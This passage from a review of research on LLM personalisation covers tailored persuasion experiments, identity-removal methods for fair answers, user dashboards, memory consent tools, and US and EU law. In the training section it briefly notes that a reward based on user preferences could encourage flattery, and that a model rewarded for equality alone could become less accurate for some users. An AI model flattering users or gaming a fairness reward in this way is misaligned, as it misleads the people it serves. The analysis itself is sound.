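None of the three tailoring approaches had a significant effect on engagement overall, and adapting the tone significantly reduced it among older adults. Six of the 12 tailored texts cost less per interaction than the generic text, three cost the same to the nearest cent and three cost more. El Fraihi and colleagues describe tailored adverts as generally cheaper per interaction, and the cheapest tailored text in each audience did cost less than the generic one.

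The figures reflect the results an advertiser would get, but they don't isolate the effect of the text. Meta's system divided each audience into separate groups, one for each advert, and then chose who in each group saw it. An advert could score well because its text persuaded people or because the system showed it to more receptive people.

A separate test showed that an advert's wording affects who sees it. The researchers set no target audience and let Meta's system choose who saw each advert. When a model had written the text for women, the share of men among the people reached fell from 63% to as low as 54%. Tailoring backfired for older adults, who made up 14% of the people reached by the image alone but only 8% for two of the three texts written for them. All the adverts promoted the same article, so other subjects might produce different patterns.

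The researchers also showed the adverts to 800 survey participants. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text as the most appealing, although it had done no better than the others on the platform. Much of the evidence on tailored persuasion, including the ratings in Simchon and colleagues' studies, comes from such surveys.

### Donations and mismatched messages

Caffier and colleagues measured donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read six social media posts for cancer charities and could give away any part of a real ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each participant saw generic posts, posts tailored to their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and posts tailored to people with different characteristics.

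In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The advantage over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent per post. That comparison combines posts by human and AI writers, and for the AI's posts alone the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

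Caffier and colleagues conclude that mismatched posts do worse than generic ones. Ratings of the AI's posts support this. In the second experiment, its generic posts averaged 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Mismatched AI posts also got fewer likes than generic ones in both experiments. But mismatched posts did not raise significantly less money than generic posts in either experiment.

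As in the fuel tax example, a good match did not raise the ratings, but a bad match clearly lowered them. Hackenburg and Margetts found a similar loss when messages were tailored to the wrong attributes, which made them only half as effective as generic ones. In a study that compares only matched and mismatched messages, this loss would look like a benefit of tailoring.

### Adaptation that readers cannot see

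In ordinary use, people may not know that a message has been adapted to them. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the personal details it was using, because people tend to think less of a message when they realise someone has targeted them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of adaptation that would be even harder to notice, in which a chatbot received data about users' bodies during the conversation.

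Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

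These are large effects for a study of persuasion, but the measurements may not have caused them. The model received the data along with instructions to infer the user's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. With the data and instructions, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. This more assertive style might have been more convincing regardless of the user's heart rate. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same instructions with another person's measurements.

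After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not significant. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the drop. Even after the disclosure, one participant could not tell what the chatbot was doing with the data. A general notice may also offer little protection. In three studies of personality-tailored political adverts, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage of targeted messages (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

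### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched text with poorly matched text, and the 81.2% figure in the debate study comes from comparing GPT-4 with people. The large experiments that compared tailored with generic text by the same model found either no detectable benefit from tailoring or a benefit of less than one percentage point.

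The remaining disagreement partly reflects the size of the experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts found a difference of −1.37 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±2.2 points, calculated from their P value. Their result is therefore compatible with the gain of 0.43 points in the larger study. Argyle and colleagues would have needed over 20 times as many participants to detect a gain that small, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants. *Tailored Truths* (2025), which later papers cite as finding no benefit from personalisation, had only 33 participants and could have missed a substantial benefit.

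A generic message that is already long and well argued leaves little for tailoring to improve. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage and was not significantly more persuasive than a person when it had no personal data. Personal details may have helped more there than they would in a 200-word essay or a long conversation full of evidence.

Results may also depend on the type of data. Age and party are weak predictors of which argument will convince someone. A person's own reasons for an opinion should be more informative, yet they added less than a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Inaccurate data can remove the benefit. In the fuel tax example, tailoring beats the generic message only if the sender classifies more than 75% of voters correctly. Models that predict race from a first name are far less accurate than that.

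There is still little evidence for some of these explanations. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation, and most of the others tested a single static message.

### Contradictory promises and loss of scrutiny

Attitude experiments measure how much each message changes its reader's attitude, but tailored messages can do harm even if they persuade no better than generic ones. If the fuel tax raises enough money for either the roads or the buses, but not both, the candidate has made at least one false promise. Commuters and parents can't detect this from their own messages, and a survey of their support for the tax would show only that both groups liked what they read.

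None of the experiments tested whether campaigns make incompatible promises. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 argue for the same position on an issue to everyone. Argyle and colleagues' set-up shows how easily one system can argue opposing positions to different people. It tried to move participants away from their starting views, so it gave some liberal arguments and others conservative ones, and each person saw only their own.

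A campaign can honestly send different people different information. If it tells renters about its housing policy and farmers about its agricultural policy, both groups may learn something useful. Campaigns can already find such audiences. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* cites a Dutch foundation that worked for more than 70 political parties, combining polls with municipal data to locate the parties' supporters.

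Opponents, journalists and other voters can challenge a claim only if they know about it. When a candidate makes a promise in a televised debate, a rival can ask how the budget will cover it, but only the recipient can question a promise made in a private message. Simchon and colleagues report that a British parliamentary committee that investigated Cambridge Analytica called targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices "more invasive than obviously false information".

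Chatbot conversations are harder still for outsiders to check, even when the chatbot has no personal data. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on information. The researchers could assess these claims because they had the transcripts. In a real campaign, only the chatbot's operator and the individual voter might have a record of what the chatbot told that voter.

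## Ways to limit unequal and stereotyped output

The most direct way to stop a user's identity from changing an answer is to withhold it from the model. A system that supplies a stored profile can leave out whatever the request doesn't need, and the experiments on retrieved history suggest that short profiles reduce quality only slightly. Users may also state their identity in the request, so some methods edit the request before the model answers.

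### Removing identity from the request

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. In one example, a user who says they are in high school asks which European countries use the euro, and the system handles the request in three steps.

1. A small model that recognises identity terms finds "high school student". A language model then judges whether removing the phrase would change what information the answer needs. Here it would not. When in doubt, the model must keep the phrase.
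2. The language model rewrites the request without the phrase and answers the rewritten version. A user with a PhD would therefore get the same content.
3. As an option, the model adapts the style of this answer to a high school student. A final check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

Some requests contain both relevant and irrelevant terms. If a pregnant teacher asks whether she can take ibuprofen, the system should remove the mention of her job but keep the mention of her pregnancy.

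The final check compares the adapted answer only with the neutral one, so it doesn't catch errors they share. In the printed example, the neutral answer gives the number of European Union countries that use the euro as twenty. Bulgaria became the twenty-first in January 2026, so the method would give every user the same outdated number.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps with 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. They measured disparity as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean score across all 18, a simpler version of Vijjini and colleagues' personalisation bias.

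The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, AmbigQA tests whether the model covers every reading of an ambiguous question, and Do-Not-Answer tests whether it refuses harmful requests. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Disparity, ordinary prompt | Disparity, identity removed | Score, no identity stated | Score, identity removed |
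|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.15 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.34 | 0.18 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| AmbigQA | 0.40 | 0.11 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.76 | 0.42 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The paper reports an average reduction in disparity of 66.3% across three models and four tests. Averaging the 12 individual reductions gives a similar figure, 65%. The paper's separate averages for the four tests (77%, 89%, 73% and 45%) have a higher mean, 71%, mainly because of one model, GPT-OSS 20B, whose disparity on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.48 to 0.25. The other two models' reductions on that test were 49% and 60%.

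These percentages describe small differences. Even without the method, Llama's TruthfulQA score for each identity was typically within a point of the average. A large reduction is also to be expected, because if the system removes every identity term, all 18 versions of a question become the same prompt. The more important result is that removing identity hardly affected quality. The largest loss was one point, on MMLU-Pro. In another test on TruthfulQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed at 97% while its disparity fell by about 81%.

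A simpler alternative is to tell the model to ignore the user's identity. This worked well in some cases, but it increased disparities in refusals of harmful requests for all three models.

The rewriting step sometimes removes or keeps the wrong words. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and accepted 98.8% of them. In one failure, the system deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept the statement that the user worked full time, probably because the question was about Americans' working hours.

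The method also needs several extra model calls per request, and the paper gives no figures for the added delay or cost. The method detects only stated identities, so a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation can still influence the answer. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to questions with objective answers and leave out recommendations and opinions, where users may want their identity taken into account.

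### Training and tests before release

Developers can also train a model to give equivalent answers when identity is irrelevant. Demir and colleagues' labelled pairs of prompts show how this could work. For an "invariant" pair, such as requests for cooking instructions from a black user and a white user, the training reward would fall as the content of the two answers diverged. Divergence would not lower the reward for a "dependent" pair, where identity is relevant.

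Claude 3 Opus answered science questions much less accurately for a less educated Iranian than for a less educated American. A model rewarded for equality alone could close this gap by becoming less accurate for the American, which would help no one. The reward therefore has to include the quality of each answer. A test should also compare every group's results with those obtained when no identity is given, as Zhang and colleagues did.

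Training can also discourage a model from using memories where they don't help. A developer could base the reward on a predictor of users' own choices, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but would first have to collect many personal judgments. Users may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a reward based on their preferences could reduce irrelevant personal references and still encourage flattery.

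Reinforcement learning reduced name-based stereotypes in OpenAI's models, but it may not have the same effect for other cues. Tests before release should include several types of cue, because names, dialects and explicit labels can produce gaps in opposite directions. They should also use realistic user data. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) called for evaluations that reflect personalisation and tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts, although such tests are slow and expensive.

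### What developers publish

In its system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety and capabilities, OpenAI publishes the result of its test for stereotyping based on users' names. The test covers gender but not race, and it can't measure stereotyping when the model has a user's chat history.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports results on BBQ, a set of questions about people described in a short text. A question might ask which of two people committed a crime when the text doesn't say. BBQ can reveal stereotypes about the people in the text, but a model could do well on it and still give worse answers to some users.

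System cards also describe deliberate differences between users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. For example, it won't engage in romantic role-play with them and is more careful about eating disorders and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests of how well a model follows the rules for minors. The age prediction can be wrong, in which case an adult loses access to permitted material or a child loses protection.

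OpenAI's Model Spec publicly sets out how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing such rules matters for fairness, because people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does and to be able to challenge it. Anthropic publishes a more specific rule, that Claude does not store information about topics such as race or religion unless the user opts in. But users who see only their own answers cannot tell from a general rule whether someone else would have received a better one.

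*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies offering AI products should disclose information about their users and how they personalise answers, and should test fairness rigorously. It also argues that companies supplying the models should study how their development decisions affect fairness, or release enough information for others to do so. Publishing more would help auditors, but to report results by group, a company would have to collect or estimate users' demographics, which conflicts with the advice to hold as little personal data as possible.

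### A dashboard for the model's picture of the user

Users could correct a model's wrong assumptions about them if they could see them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that displays a model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. TalkTuner reads these estimates from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using probes like those described earlier, and updates them as the conversation continues. Users can set an attribute to 100% or 0%, which changes the model's activations, and then ask for a new answer.

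The controls strongly affected the answers. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated answers with the attribute set to opposite values, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some changes were clear errors. The model's initial answer to a question about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights, but with status set to low, the answer stated that there were no direct flights.

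Nineteen people then used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Sixteen were students or researchers, so their reactions may not be typical. After six turns, the model's estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, so women had more errors to correct.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after setting socioeconomic status to low. A woman received better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting didn't match her profile. The dashboard let her avoid the problem, but a woman who didn't change the setting would still have received the worse answer.

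Participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6.0 out of 7, but five found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses. One participant pointed out that correcting the guesses can also be unpleasant, because a poor user might have to declare a low socioeconomic status. Other developers would need access to a model's activations to build such a dashboard, and most commercial models don't provide it.

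### What users want to correct or restrict

In a later study, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from 18 people's real ChatGPT conversations and showed which messages had led to each one. Participants rated 215 inferences, about half of which they had chosen themselves. The tool had added others that it flagged as especially sensitive.

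They judged 77% of the inferences accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

Of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. An edit button solves the problem when an inference is inaccurate. One participant, for example, wanted to tell the system that it had mistaken a single request for a habit. When an inference is accurate, users need a way to restrict how the system uses it. A single switch for personalisation isn't enough, because participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using an inference to improve conversations (3.8), but much less comfortable with its use by advertisers (2.6) or by outside services that act on the user's behalf (2.3).

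### Consent and adaptation on request

Current memory settings mostly let users remove information after the chatbot has saved it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* points out that OpenAI's help page told users in early 2026 that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered, yet ChatGPT had started nearly all the updates in the study's logs itself. OpenAI does disclose, in documentation cited by *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But many users don't know the feature exists, so leaving it on is weak evidence of consent.

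In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that screens conversations before they enter an AI assistant's memory. They collected 179 cases in which people had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget, and sorted them into 15 categories, including health and emotionally vulnerable experiences. Their prototype, FENCE, protects all 15 by default, and users can deselect any of them. If a message fits a protected category, the assistant can still use it in the current conversation, but the system keeps the whole conversation out of memory.

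Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings. Only three found the ordinary settings page without help, while seven asked the chatbot to forget. Participants rated FENCE as easier to understand, more usable and more trustworthy, but the reduction in mental effort was not statistically significant.

FENCE can also block too much. On a set of test messages, the model it uses found 82% of the matches with a category, and 68% of its positive decisions were correct. About one in ten decisions should have been positive. If a category applied to only 2% of a person's messages, then at the same error rates only about 27% of the positive decisions would be correct. Each false positive would remove a conversation from memory unless the user reversed it.

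A stricter approach is to adapt only when the user asks. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes settings that users choose from changes that a system makes based on its model of the person. Chosen settings are more transparent, but they take effort and put people with less time, confidence or technical knowledge at a disadvantage. These people may include the users who already get worse answers.

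Permission to store a fact also differs from permission to mention it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions expected memories to suit the present situation and emotional context. Someone might want a chatbot to remember a bereavement but not mention it while they are planning a party. No consent form can cover every case, so the model still has to infer when mentioning a memory is appropriate.

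### Bounds on personalisation

Some people would choose a chatbot that confirms their prejudices, so users' preferences can't be the only guide to how a model behaves. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, propose three levels of control. National or international rules would set restrictions that nobody could switch off, such as a ban on illegal content. Organisations that offer a model could add their own restrictions or requirements. Within those limits, individuals could adapt the model to their own values and tastes.

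For example, a law might forbid a lender's chatbot from varying loan terms by race, and a health service might require its chatbot to give every patient the same medical facts. A patient could still ask for short answers in plain language, or for advice that fits a religious diet.

The framework defines who may decide, but not where each limit should be. Dominant groups could also impose their values, because governments and companies set the outer limits. But if the limits are too loose, a model that follows individuals' preferences may isolate them from other views.

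People often object that removing identity altogether also removes adaptation that users want. TalkTuner misclassified one man as a woman and suggested dresses, but he would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men. A Black student may want a list of universities to include historically Black ones. A ban on using race or gender would also produce wrong results for the prompts Demir and colleagues labelled "dependent".

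The objection is much weaker when the answer should be the same for everyone. A user who states their religion still wants a correct answer about house prices. Recommendations are harder. A model can ask what the user wants or offer a general list along with a tailored one, but both take more of the user's time.

### Housing and credit law in the United States

US federal law prohibits discrimination in certain transactions but has no general ban on profiling. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin in the sale and rental of homes, including in advertisements and other statements about them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits creditors from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age.

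Directing Black and White buyers to different neighbourhoods, known as steering, is illegal for an estate agent. The law is less clear when a general chatbot does the same, because the company behind it is neither selling nor renting a home. The argument for liability is stronger if a letting agency runs the chatbot or pays for the recommendation. Rules against credit discrimination also apply to businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders, so they might cover a chatbot company that earns fees by sending users to card issuers.

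Regulators have already applied housing law to automated advertising. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to change how its system chose who saw housing adverts. That case concerned paid adverts, not unpaid answers to users' questions. A company might also invoke Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what others post, but it is disputed whether the law covers text that the company's own model writes.

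If a generic answer, such as the same list of neighbourhoods for everyone, serves one group worse, a legal claim would have to rest on disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of a neutral practice. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In April 2025, however, the president directed federal agencies by executive order to give them low priority, which leaves enforcement mostly to private lawsuits and the states.

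### Profiling rules in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour. A stored chatbot profile would usually fit this definition. Xu and colleagues note that the law gives extra protection to special categories of data, including ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exemption to process such data.

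In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive attribute indirectly. A saved note that a user attends a mosque would therefore probably be protected. It is unsettled whether the protection extends to an unrecorded guess about religion that exists only briefly in a model's activations.

People can also demand access to their data and correction of errors. A company can show and edit a saved memory fairly easily, but would need something like TalkTuner to do the same for an inference inside the model.

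Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic loan rejection. When a chatbot suggests a lower salary target to a woman, she still decides what to ask for, so Article 22 may not apply even if the advice costs her money. However, the Court of Justice took a broad view in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Courts would have to decide whether similar reasoning covers advice given to the person concerned.

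The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special categories of data, even with the user's consent, and from targeting adverts at minors through profiling. Monteiro and colleagues report that OpenAI has introduced adverts based on the content of chatbot conversations. The bans may not cover these adverts, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and distributes it to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation doesn't clearly fit that definition.

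Rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political adverts only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent. They may not use special categories of data for profiling. Each advert must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and shows whether the advert was targeted. This label would give the commuters and parents in the fuel tax example a reason to compare messages.

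These rules would probably cover a campaign that pays to send voters messages tailored by a language model. They might also cover a party's own chatbot if it adapts its arguments to a stored profile. They probably don't apply when an ordinary assistant answers a voter's question about the fuel tax and slants the answer towards the politics it has inferred for that voter, because no political sponsor is behind the answer. The voter would then have to rely on the GDPR.
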